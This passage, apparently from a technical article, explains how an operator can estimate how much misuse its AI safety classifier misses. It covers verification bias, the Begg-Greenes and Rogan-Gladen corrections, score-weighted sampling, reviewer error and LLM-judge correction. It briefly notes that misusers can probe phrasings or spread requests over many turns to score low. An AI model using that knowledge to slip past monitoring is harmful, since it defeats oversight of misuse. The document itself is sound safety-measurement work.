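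Reviewers may also check flagged and unflagged cases in different ways, a problem the medical literature calls differential verification. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 had angiography, the reference standard. For the other 74, the investigators relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. The same problem would arise if an operator had weapons experts read the flagged conversations and used a cheap automated check for the rest. If the automated check detected only half of the misuse in those conversations, it would find 5 of the 10 misses, and the miss rate would appear to be 5/95, or 5.3%, even though the operator had checked every conversation.

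### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. It uses two facts that the operator knows for all its traffic, the number of flagged conversations and the number of unflagged ones. Write F for the flagged share of traffic, a for the share of checked flagged conversations that are misuse, and b for the share of checked unflagged conversations that are misuse. If the checked conversations in each group are typical of that group, then flagged misuse makes up F × a of all traffic and missed misuse makes up (1 − F) × b. The miss rate is the second divided by the sum of the two:

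miss rate = (1 − F) × b / [F × a + (1 − F) × b].

The correction scales each group of checked conversations up to its full size before combining them. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, apply it to a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Doctors checked only 471 of them with angiography, and most of those had a positive scan:

| Scan result | Patients | Checked | Diseased among the checked | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
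|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 (45.7%) | 650 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 (11.4%) | 144 |

Among the checked patients, the scan missed 5 of 200 cases, or 2.5%. The correction raised the estimate to 144 of 794, or 18.1%. Doctors had checked 30% of the patients with positive scans but only 3.5% of those with negative scans, so each diseased patient found in the negative group represented many more who were never checked.

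The correction assumes that, among conversations with the same classifier result, reviewers are equally likely to check misuse and benign conversations. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". An operator can relax it by applying the correction separately within groups based on recorded features, such as customer, language or account history. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does this for studies in which who gets checked depends on the combined results of several screening tests.

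When reviewers check a larger share of some groups of conversations than others, pooling the results can distort the estimated miss rate. Suppose that 10,000 of the unflagged conversations come from accounts the classifier has flagged before, and that these contain 5 of the 10 misses. Reviewers check all 10,000, plus a random 100,000 of the others, where they find 0.5 misses on average. If the operator pools the two groups, it has 5.5 misses in 110,000 checks, which scales up to 50 misses and a miss rate of 36%. If it keeps them separate, it scales only the 0.5 up to 5 and adds the 5 misses from the fully checked group, which gives the correct total of 10.

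Grouping doesn't help if the decision to check depends on something the operator didn't record. Arifin and Yusof analysed the same heart scan data with a method that allows for doctors having chosen patients partly by whether they had the disease, for example because a patient looked unwell. The estimated miss rate rose to 28.8%. The same 471 checked patients can thus produce an estimate of 2.5%, 18.1% or 28.8%, depending on the method. Choosing between the last two requires knowing why the doctors ordered each angiogram, which the test results don't show.

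### Checks prompted by tips

User reports badly violate the assumption, because people report a conversation when they have some reason to think it is misuse. In the example, reviewers checked 50 reported conversations and found 2 cases, so b is 4%. Applying this rate to all 998,910 unflagged conversations gives about 40,000 misses and a miss rate of 99.8%, compared with 2% without the correction.

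*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that when the test result alone decides who gets checked, the share of checked patients who have the disease is right for each result. When other information about the patient also affects who is checked, that share is wrong, and the correction scales up the error. This happened in the example, where reviewers checked 2 of the 10 missed cases but only 48 of the 998,900 unflagged benign conversations, so a missed case was about 4,200 times as likely to be checked. An operator that knew this ratio could divide it out. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension of the correction that does this, but note that such ratios are usually unknown and hard to estimate, so the method takes a range of possible ratios and gives a range of answers.

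Even a slight preference for checking true cases causes some error. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, simulated checks of algorithms that search health records for a disease. In one set of simulations, they made the odds of being checked 1.2 times as high for diseased patients as for other patients with similar risk scores. This lowered the estimated sensitivity, and the confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

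Tips are still useful if the operator keeps them apart from the random checks. It can treat the 50 reported conversations as a separate group, count the 2 misses in that group once each, and draw a random sample from the 998,860 conversations that nobody reported. Tips also set a lower limit on the miss rate. If reviewers have confirmed 90 flagged cases and 2 misses, the miss rate for the period is at least 2/92, even though that figure was wrong as an estimate.

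The gap between this minimum and the higher true rate depends on who reports misuse. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures harmful content. They warn that many harms are under-reported and that some users don't report content they were looking for. The second problem is worse for an AI model because the user is the only person in most conversations, and someone who has just obtained instructions for a weapon won't report the conversation.

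### The cost of rarity

A random sample of unflagged conversations satisfies the assumption by design, because chance alone decides which ones reviewers check. Tang and colleagues recommend checking all the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest. If reviewers check n of the U unflagged conversations and find x cases of misuse, the estimated number of misses is x × U/n. The difficulty is that x will usually be tiny. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 of the 998,910 unflagged conversations, among which there are 10 misses:

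| Misses found in 100,000 checks | Chance of this result | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 25% |

The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but in any single sample the classifier may appear to miss no misuse or a quarter of it.

Medical studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients, of whom 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these 100 and find 50 cancers, then biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5. The corrected miss rate is 43%, compared with 9% among the biopsied patients alone. If the 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers, the corrected rate would be 23%, and if they had found 1, it would be 13%. Cronin and Vickers object that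 no robust method should produce such different estimates because of one patient in 500.

The same weakness appears in published work. A study of a self-administered swab test for HPV reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but it had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%. By contrast, a large heart scan study with 32 known misses had a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have changed only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40. Simulations also show that checking a larger share of patients doesn't help much if the additional checks go to patients who are unlikely to be misses. Even with 60% of patients checked, the corrected results were unstable when almost none of the checks were in the group that contained the misses.

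Tang and colleagues measured the instability in real records, because reviewers had read the charts of all their breast cancer patients. Within three years of diagnosis, 108 of 2,503 patients had a recurrence, and the algorithm missed 40 of them (37%). The researchers then drew a random sample of 125 unflagged charts, estimated the miss rate, and repeated this 500 times. The middle 95% of the estimates ran from 13% to 55%. On average, a sample of 125 charts contains only about 2 of the 40 missed recurrences, even though recurrence was more than 400 times as common as misuse is in the example.

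When misuse occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, reviewers who check a moderate sample of unflagged conversations will most likely find none. If they check 10,000 and find no misuse, the rule of three puts the upper limit for the unflagged group at 3 in 10,000. That allows about 300 misses among the 998,910 unflagged conversations. With the 90 confirmed flags, there could be 390 true cases in total, so the miss rate could be as high as 300/390, or 77%.

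For a lower limit, the operator can work backwards. With H confirmed cases among the flags, a miss rate of m corresponds to H × m/(1 − m) misses. Setting this equal to 3U/n and solving for n gives

checks needed, with no misuse found = 3 × (U/H) × (1 − m)/m.

| Upper limit to be shown | Misses it allows | Checks needed | Chance of finding none if there are 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 300 | 10,000 | 90% |
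| 50% | 90 | 33,000 | 71% |
| 20% | 22.5 | 133,000 | 24% |
| 15% | 16 | 189,000 | 12% |

Checking 133,000 conversations at two minutes each would take about 4,400 hours, and the plan would probably still fail. It works only if reviewers find no misses, and with 10 real misses the chance of that is about 24%. If reviewers find even one, the operator can't claim a miss rate below 20%, even though the true rate is 10%. To succeed about 95% of the time, the operator would have to check roughly half of all unflagged conversations.

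The rule of three slightly overstates how many conversations reviewers must check, because it ignores that they never check the same one twice. Tang and colleagues give an exact formula for samples in which reviewers find no missed cases. With the rule's 5% error probability in place of their stricter 2.5%, the formula gives about 122,000 conversations instead of the rule's 133,000.

Waiting for more traffic doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, which depends on the ratio of unflagged conversations to confirmed flags. Over ten million conversations, both would be ten times as large, so the ratio would stay the same. The operator could spread the same 133,000 checks over the longer period, but the limit would then apply to the average over that period. Fewer checks are needed when misuse is more common. If reviewers had confirmed 900 flagged cases in the million, 10,000 checks that found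 no misuse would put the limit at 25% instead of 77%.

### Discarded documents in legal discovery

Lawyers routinely solve a similar problem. Before a trial, each side may have to hand over documents relevant to the dispute, and large companies use software to find these among millions of files. To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, reviewers read a random sample of the files it discarded. Lawyers call this an elusion test. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which is the same as the false omission rate.

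Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents, of which 50,000 are relevant. The software selects 100,000, including 45,000 relevant ones, and discards 900,000, including the other 5,000. Its miss rate is 10%, the same as the misuse classifier's. A random sample of 3,000 discarded documents would contain about 17 relevant ones. Scaling 17 up to all 900,000 discarded documents gives an estimate of 5,100 missed documents and a miss rate of 10.2%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 15%. Checking 3,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly find no misuse, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 92%, as in the earlier example.

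The elusion test works in this case because 5% of the documents are relevant, whereas only 0.01% of the conversations are misuse. The test can also mislead lawyers when relevant documents are rare, because elusion can be low even when the miss rate is high.

In legal discovery, the employees who wrote the documents usually didn't know which software would later search them. But people who misuse an AI model can find out what gets flagged and change how they write, so last month's sample may be a poor guide to this month's misses, no matter how many conversations the operator checked.

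### Sampling more heavily at high scores

Reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by checking the unflagged conversations with the highest classifier scores, because many missed cases will have scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 8 of the 10 misses are in the top-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations. Reviewers can find all 8 by checking those 9,989 conversations, whereas a random sample of the same size from all unflagged traffic would contain 0.1 misses on average.

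Checking by score is also selective verification, but the operator chose the selection rule and knows exactly how it works. It can therefore correct the distortion by inverse-probability weighting, which counts each miss found as one divided by its probability of being checked. If reviewers check half of the top 1% and one in a hundred of the others, each miss they find counts as 2 in the top group and 100 in the rest. On average, they would find 4 misses in the top group and 0.02 in the rest, giving an estimated total of 4 × 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 10, which is correct.

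In about 98% of samples, reviewers find neither of the 2 low-scoring misses. If they find 4 misses in the top group, the estimate is then 8 misses and a miss rate of 8.2%. If they also find one low-scoring miss, the estimate jumps to 108 misses and a miss rate of 54.5%. An operator that got the lower estimate might trust it because nothing looked unusual.

*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube uses this kind of sampling to estimate how many of its videos break the rules, and derives that sampling is most efficient when the probability of checking an item is proportional to the square root of the share of violations at its score. In the misuse example, misses are about 400 times as common in the top 1% as in the rest, so reviewers should check the top group 20 times as densely. With 10,000 checks, this means about 1,700 in the top group and 8,300 in the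 rest. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is then 17, compared with 31 for a simple random sample, but this is still more than the 10 misses the operator is trying to count.

Most of the checks go to the low-scoring group, even though it contains only 2 of the 10 misses, because the number of misses there is the most uncertain. Suppose the operator instead checks the whole top 1%, finds the 8 misses, and then checks a random 10,000 of the remaining 988,921 conversations without finding any more. The remainder could still contain about 297 misses. Adding the 8 already found gives 305 misses against 90 confirmed flags, so the upper limit on the share of true cases missed is 77%. The operator would get the same limit from 10,000 random checks that ignored the scores.

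Proving that the miss rate is below 20% would still require about 205,000 checks of the remainder with no misuse found, because 8 misses are already known and the remainder would have to contain fewer than 14.5 more. The remainder actually contains only 2 misses, so the reviewers have a 63% chance of finding neither. A simple random sample with the same total number of checks would prove the rate is below 20% only about a third of the time.

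Low-scoring misses may also be the most important ones. Misuse spread over many turns is likely to get low scores throughout, and so are requests from someone who has tested phrasings against the classifier. Liu warns that people who upload bad videos may shift towards ones that are harder for the classifier to detect, so past data can direct reviewers to the wrong scores. As a remedy, Liu recommends reserving part of the sample, typically between a tenth and a half, for items drawn without regard to score. This also limits the weights. If a tenth of the sample is drawn this way, no item counts for more than ten times what it would in an ordinary random sample.

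Sampling few low-scoring conversations also makes the calculated uncertainty unreliable. In one of Liu's examples, a sample of 10,000 contains 6.7 violations from the low-risk group on average. About a third of the time it contains 5 or fewer, and the calculated standard error is then at least 9% too small. The problem is much worse for an operator that expects 0.02 misses from its low-scoring group, because the usual formula gives that group a standard error of zero whenever reviewers find no misses. The operator has to calculate an upper limit for the group separately, as above.

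Weighting also requires that every conversation have some chance of being checked. If an operator keeps no records for certain business customers, reviewers can't sample their conversations, and weighting can't correct for the missing data. The same is true if reviewers never finish part of the sample. Liu gives the example of a queue in which reviewers check the highest scores first, so the unfinished items mostly have low scores. Dividing by the number of finished reviews would then bias the estimate. Calculating the violation rate separately at each score avoids this, as long as the finished items at a given score are typical of that score.

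### How platforms measure rare violations

Content platforms have more experience than AI companies in estimating rare violations from samples, and have published more about it. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year, typically sampling 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy area. An item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score, and a small constant is added to the score so that even the safest-looking item can be drawn. A language model labels the sampled items, and people check some of the labels. In three policy areas, sampling by score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8.

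Sampling too heavily from high-scoring items makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation in which 0.5% of items broke the rules, Dobi and colleagues varied how strongly the risk score influenced which items were sampled. Sampling in proportion to the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than sampling without regard to it. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as proportional sampling did, because a few low-scoring violations with enormous weights dominated the estimate. With weighting, a poor score reduces precision but does not bias the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less informative, the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average.

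*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines scores and groups by first dividing the items into groups and then sampling by score within each group. On a set of handwritten digits, with 100 labels, the squared error of the estimates was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On a small breast cancer data set, sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, and adding the groups improved the estimates. On another set of digits, though, the groups reduced the benefit. These tests measure a classifier's overall error rate, which was at least 0.44% in all six data sets. In the misuse example, only 0.001% of unflagged conversations are misses, so the groups would have to be very large before reviewers found anything in them.

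Tang and colleagues used a first round of checks to estimate how best to allocate the rest. This narrowed the intervals by about 4% in simulations where the risk score predicted the missed cases well, but it brought no consistent benefit in the breast cancer records. An operator looking for 10 misses in a million conversations could expect even less from a first round, because it would most likely contain no misses and so give no information about where they are.

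Platforms usually want to know prevalence, but a satisfactory estimate of prevalence can still give a poor estimate of the miss rate. Liu says that YouTube needs about 100 violations in its sample to estimate prevalence with a relative error of no more than 20%. Suppose an operator estimated with that precision that its million conversations included 100 cases of misuse, and reviewers had confirmed 90 flagged cases. The true number could be anywhere from 90 to 120, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, the operator would have to find about 100 of them. At the estimated rate of 10 misses per million conversations, that would mean checking every unflagged conversation in ten million.

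Because checking items directly takes so much work, some researchers use the classifier's scores to estimate what the missing checks would have found. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) uses a small set of labelled items to estimate the probability of a violation at each score, then uses those probabilities to estimate the prevalence among all items and an upper limit on it. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, combine a similar step with sampling by score, and report accurate estimates of the F1 score for rare categories from fewer than 300 labels.

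Such methods can work well where the labelled items include violations. At low scores there may be none, and the estimate then depends on the method. Liu notes that a regression will extend the pattern from high scores down to low ones, while counting violations within each range of scores will give zero for the low ranges. If the regression put the rate among the 988,921 low-scoring conversations at 1 in 500,000, the operator would estimate about 2 further misses, compared with about 200 at a rate of 1 in 5,000. A sample of a few hundred labels is too small to distinguish between these rates.

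*How much malware is out there, anyway?*, from the security company Sophos, estimates, without checking unflagged files, how many malicious files the company's classifier missed on customers' computers. Sophos researchers measured the classifier's sensitivity and false alarm rate on customer files they already knew to be malicious or benign, then worked out which amounts of malware would be consistent with the number of files flagged. For one week in May 2020, they estimated that the classifier missed about 40,000 malicious files, and their 95% interval for the share of files that were malware was 0.06% to 0.6%.

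The estimate depends on the assumption that the known malware resembles the rest. If researchers know about most of it only because something detected it, the estimated number of misses will be too low. An operator of a misuse classifier would underestimate its misses in the same way if it treated its 92 known cases as typical. It would estimate the classifier's sensitivity as 90/92, divide the 90 confirmed flags by that figure, and conclude that its traffic contained 92 cases of misuse, 2 of them missed.

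## Errors in the reference labels

The corrections for selective checking assume that reviewers correctly label every conversation they read. An unflagged conversation counts as a miss only if its reference label is misuse, so labeling errors carry over into the estimated miss rate. Misuse has no physical test like the biopsies that doctors can often use to confirm a disease, so the labels depend on how reviewers, or a language model in their place, judge the text.

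### Mistakes and disagreements

The text of a request often doesn't show why someone is asking. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question about a virus and get the same answer. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI partly avoided this problem by sorting responses by the help they contain, regardless of the user's intent. Its high-risk dual-use category includes any "meaningfully uplifting" help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user is developing a vaccine. General scientific explanations count as low-risk.

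Experts still have to decide how much help counts as meaningful. The biology experts who labelled the reasoning monitor's test set calibrated their judgements against each other, but the system card doesn't report how often they disagreed. OpenAI also planned to give vetted customers detailed answers to dual-use questions. The same exchange could then be allowed in one account but not in another, so a reviewer who saw only the text couldn't tell whether it broke the rules.

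Some labelling errors are random. A tired reviewer may misread a conversation, but would probably label it correctly the second time, and a colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake. If three reviewers each wrongly label 1 in 1,000 benign conversations as misuse, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will wrongly label only about 3 in a million.

Voting doesn't resolve a disagreement about what counts as misuse. Suppose a broader definition adds 100 borderline dual-use conversations to the 100 true cases in the million-conversation example, and the classifier flags 40 of the borderline ones. The miss rate is 10% under the narrow definition and 35% (70/200) under the broad one. Both figures are correct, but if half the reviewers use each definition, the measured miss rate won't match either. The operator therefore has to choose one definition before labelling starts or report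 a miss rate for each.

### False misses and overlooked misses

Suppose the operator has settled the definition and its reviewers have a specificity of 99.9%. They check 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations. Almost certainly all or nearly all of these are benign, but the reviewers label about 10 of them as misuse. Scaling this up to all 998,910 unflagged conversations gives an estimate of about 1,000 misses. With 90 confirmed catches, the estimated miss rate is 1,000/1,090, or about 92%, while the true rate is 10%.

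A larger sample would not help. The next table shows what would happen if reviewers read every conversation in the example and recognised all the real misuse:

| Benign conversations that reviewers label as misuse | False misses | Real misses | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 11% |

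The reviewers' false positive rate has to be well below the share of unflagged conversations that are misuse, which is 1 in 100,000, for the estimate to be good. False positives would also prevent an operator from proving a low miss rate by finding no misuse in 133,000 checks. At a specificity of 99.9%, its reviewers would report about 133 misses even if there were none.

Reviewers can also make the miss rate look too low by overlooking cases the classifier missed. Suppose a language model reviews the conversations, confirms all 90 of the classifier's catches and overlooks 8 of its 10 misses. The miss rate then appears to be 2/92, or about 2%, when it is actually 10%.

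A labeller that overlooks some misuse distorts the estimated miss rate only if it recognises different shares of the classifier's catches and misses. If it overlooked a fifth of each, it would recognise 72 of the 90 catches and 8 of the 10 misses, and the estimate would still be 8/80, or 10%. A miss that the labeller overlooks has the same effect as one that nobody checked, so the formula for verification bias applies here too, with the shares of catches and misses that the labeller recognises replacing the shares that reviewers check. The labeller will probably recognise a smaller share of the misses, since conversations that are hard for the classifier will often be hard for the labeller too.

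The two kinds of error can also offset each other. If the labelling model recognised only 2 of the 10 misses and wrongly labelled 10 benign conversations as misuse, the miss rate would appear to be 12/102, or about 12%. This is close to the true 10%, although 10 of the 12 supposed misses are benign.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An operator that knows its labeller's error rates can try to subtract the errors. Rogan and Gladen published the standard method in 1978. Write π for the true share of misuse in a group of conversations, α for the labeller's sensitivity and β for its specificity. The labeller correctly reports απ of the group as misuse and wrongly reports (1 − β)(1 − π). The total share it reports is therefore

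p = απ + (1 − β)(1 − π) = π(α + β − 1) + (1 − β).

Solving for π gives

π = (p + β − 1) / (α + β − 1).

The numerator subtracts the labeller's false positive rate, and the denominator adjusts for the misuse the labeller misses. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when α = 1 − β. The labeller is then just as likely to report misuse in a benign conversation as in a true case, so its reports can't help distinguish the two.

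The correction works well for flagged conversations. Suppose the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Of the 1,090 flagged conversations, it labels 82 as misuse: 81 of the 90 true cases and 1 benign conversation. So p is 82/1,090, or 7.5%. The formula gives a π of 8.3%, or 90 cases, which matches the true number.

Among the unflagged conversations, the false positive rate of 0.1% is about 100 times the prevalence. In a random sample of 10,000, the labeller reports about 10 cases, nearly all of them false. The corrected estimate then depends on whether it happens to report slightly more or slightly fewer:

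| Reported in 10,000 | Estimated misses among all unflagged | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −222 | impossible |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 111 | 55% |
| 12 | 222 | 71% |

The estimate is correct on average, but in about 45% of samples it is negative. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, which applies the correction to antibody tests, replaces negative estimates with zero. This avoids impossible results but raises the average estimate, which in the example would go from 10 misses to about 140.

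If the labeller reads all 998,910 unflagged conversations, there is no sampling error, but the operator must know the labeller's specificity almost exactly. The labeller reports about 1,008 cases, of which 999 are false. If the operator believed the specificity was 99.91% instead of 99.90%, it would subtract too few false cases and estimate 121 misses, for a miss rate of 57%. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 1 in 100,000 would take about ten million conversations already known to be benign. Even then, the standard error would correspond to about 10 misses, which is also the true number of misses.

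The labellers' error rates must also be measured on conversations like the ones being labelled. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased accuracy estimates for the application at hand. Labellers are subject to spectrum effects, just as classifiers are. The benign conversations that a classifier flags tend to resemble misuse, so a labeller will probably make more mistakes on them than on everyday chats. The operator therefore needs separate estimates of the labeller's specificity for flagged and unflagged conversations.

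### Reviewing the apparent misses again

The operator can have experts reread each apparent miss instead of subtracting an estimated number of false misses. If the first reviewers read all the unflagged conversations with a specificity of 99.9%, they report 10 real misses and 999 false ones. If the experts have the same specificity and their errors are independent of the first reviewers' errors, they will keep the 10 real misses and about 1 false one, so the miss rate appears to be 11/101, or 11%. The experts have to read only 1,009 conversations.

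The second review is much less effective if the experts make the same mistakes as the first reviewers. A harmless conversation that looked like misuse to a first reviewer may also look like misuse to an expert, especially if both use the same loose definition. Experts can correct such errors only if they have something the first reviewers lacked, such as specialist knowledge or more context.

More context can also bias reviewers. Radiologists sometimes re-examine the earlier scans of women later diagnosed with cancer to see whether the cancer was already visible. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports that the share of cancers counted as missed in such reviews ranges from 10% to 35%, and depends on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis. A reviewer who knows that the operator later banned an account may similarly find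 misuse in an ambiguous conversation.

Second review cannot find misses that the first labeller overlooked, because the experts never see them. If a language model recognises only 2 of the 10 misses, the experts will confirm those 2 and the miss rate will still appear to be 2%. That figure may even seem more trustworthy because experts have checked it.

Rereading only the apparent misses makes the miss rate look too low, because any false alarms that were wrongly confirmed as misuse still count as catches. Suppose the first reviewers wrongly confirmed 50 of the classifier's 1,000 false alarms. The classifier would seem to have caught 140 cases, and with 10 confirmed misses, its miss rate would appear to be 10/150, or 6.7%. The experts should therefore reread the apparent catches too.

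To find the 8 overlooked misses, the experts would have to search nearly a million conversations that the model had labelled benign. It is more practical to mix known cases of misuse into their review queue and count how many they overlook. Evans and colleagues did this with radiologists to test whether experts miss cases more often when cases are rare.

### Reviewers who rarely see misuse

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in the laboratory that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep answering "no" begin to give up sooner, often before they have had time to find a target.

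Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued in 2007 that people often see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer:

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
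| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, the remaining differences were not statistically significant. But the groups were small, and the effect persisted in later experiments that also allowed corrections and used realistic X-ray images of luggage.

Evans and colleagues tested the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of patients with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed 12% of the cancers. Every cancer missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven of those 15 were found by all six.

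This experiment is the most relevant, because the readers were experts doing their real job. However, the clinic and laboratory conditions differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a test, and each mammogram had one reader in the clinic and six in the laboratory. The 30% is also imprecise, because it is based on 50 cancers, and its Wilson interval runs from 19% to 44%.

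*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, but suggests that the task may have been too easy. Rarity may have a stronger effect when targets are extremely rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches by players of a smartphone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

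All these experiments used images, so the effect may be larger or smaller when people read conversations. If it occurs, reviewers will overlook a larger share of the misuse in unflagged conversations, where misuse is much rarer (0.001%) than in flagged ones (8%), and the estimated miss rate will be too low. If reviewers recognised 92% of the misuse in the flagged group and 27% in the unflagged group, the true miss rate of 10% would appear to be about 3%.

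Rarity also reduces false positives, because people become less willing to report a target. In the group that couldn't correct their answers, Fleck and Mitroff found that the false positive rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. An operator that measured its reviewers on a test set with 50% misuse could therefore get both error rates wrong. If it used a false positive rate of 0.70% in the Rogan-Gladen formula when the true rate during the review was 0.06%, it would subtract about 7,000 false misses when the reviewers had reported only about 600. The estimated number of misses would then be far below zero.

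Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, which suggests that shorter shifts might help.

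An operator can limit the damage, though not remove the effect, by shuffling the 1,090 flagged conversations together with 10,000 unflagged ones and hiding which are which. About 0.8% of the queue is then misuse, and reviewers approach every conversation with the same expectations. They may still overlook some misuse, but rarity no longer makes them overlook a larger share of the misuse the classifier missed than of the misuse it caught. Any remaining difference between those shares comes from how hard the cases are to recognise.

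### Correcting the labels of language models

Paying people to label a million conversations is expensive, so the labeller is often a language model. Researchers call a model used this way a judge, and they have recently proposed several ways to correct its errors with a small set of human labels. These methods estimate a proportion, such as the share of correct answers. To estimate a miss rate, an operator would estimate the share of misuse separately among flagged and unflagged conversations, then combine the two estimates.

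Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the Rogan-Gladen formula. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled examples, and they assume that people agree on the labels or have a rule for settling disagreements. If the judge alone labels n conversations, and people label m₁ misuse cases and m₀ benign conversations, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

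[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × β(1 − β)/m₀ + π² × α(1 − α)/m₁] / (α + β − 1)².

When misuse is rare, π² is tiny and the last term is close to zero. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the judge's specificity, so most of the labelling effort should go to benign conversations. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, Lee and colleagues' rule calls for labelling about 100 benign conversations for every misuse case.

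Without estimating sensitivity or specificity, prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, takes the share of conversations that the judge classifies as misuse and subtracts the judge's average overcount in a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose a judge classifies 1,008 of all the unflagged conversations as misuse, and people label 10,000 of those conversations, chosen at random. If the judge made 10 more false positives than false negatives in the sample, the estimate is about 9 misses by the classifier. A difference of 9 would give an estimate of 109 misses, and a difference of 11 would give −91.

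A later version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = misuse share in the human-labelled sample + λ × (judge's share in the other conversations − judge's share in the human-labelled sample).

With λ = 1, PPI++ is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be under the paper's assumptions. In the example, the best λ is about 0.009, so the most precise method gives the judge almost no weight and relies on the 10,000 human labels, which will most likely include no misses.

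Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. By their condition, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity is worth using only if misuse makes up more than about 0.14% of the conversations, which is about 140 times its share of the unflagged conversations.

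The methods also need different human-labelled samples:

| Method | Conversations that people must label | What must be the same in the sample and in the unflagged traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Misuse and benign conversations, in any proportion | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample of unflagged conversations | The judge's average overcount |
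| PPI++ | A random sample of unflagged conversations | The share of misuse, and how the judge's labels relate to the human ones |

Only Rogan-Gladen allows the operator to add extra misuse cases to the human-labelled sample. Suppose people label 500 misuse cases and 500 benign conversations, and the judge overlooks about 50 of the misuse cases. The judge then undercounts misuse by about 5% of the sample. Prediction-powered inference would add this 5% to the judge's figure for the unflagged conversations and estimate about 50,000 misses.

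The Rogan-Gladen correction works only if the judge recognises the misuse cases the operator adds as often as it recognises the ones the classifier misses. If the operator adds plain requests and the classifier mostly misses disguised ones, the estimate of the judge's sensitivity will be too high and the estimated number of misses too low.

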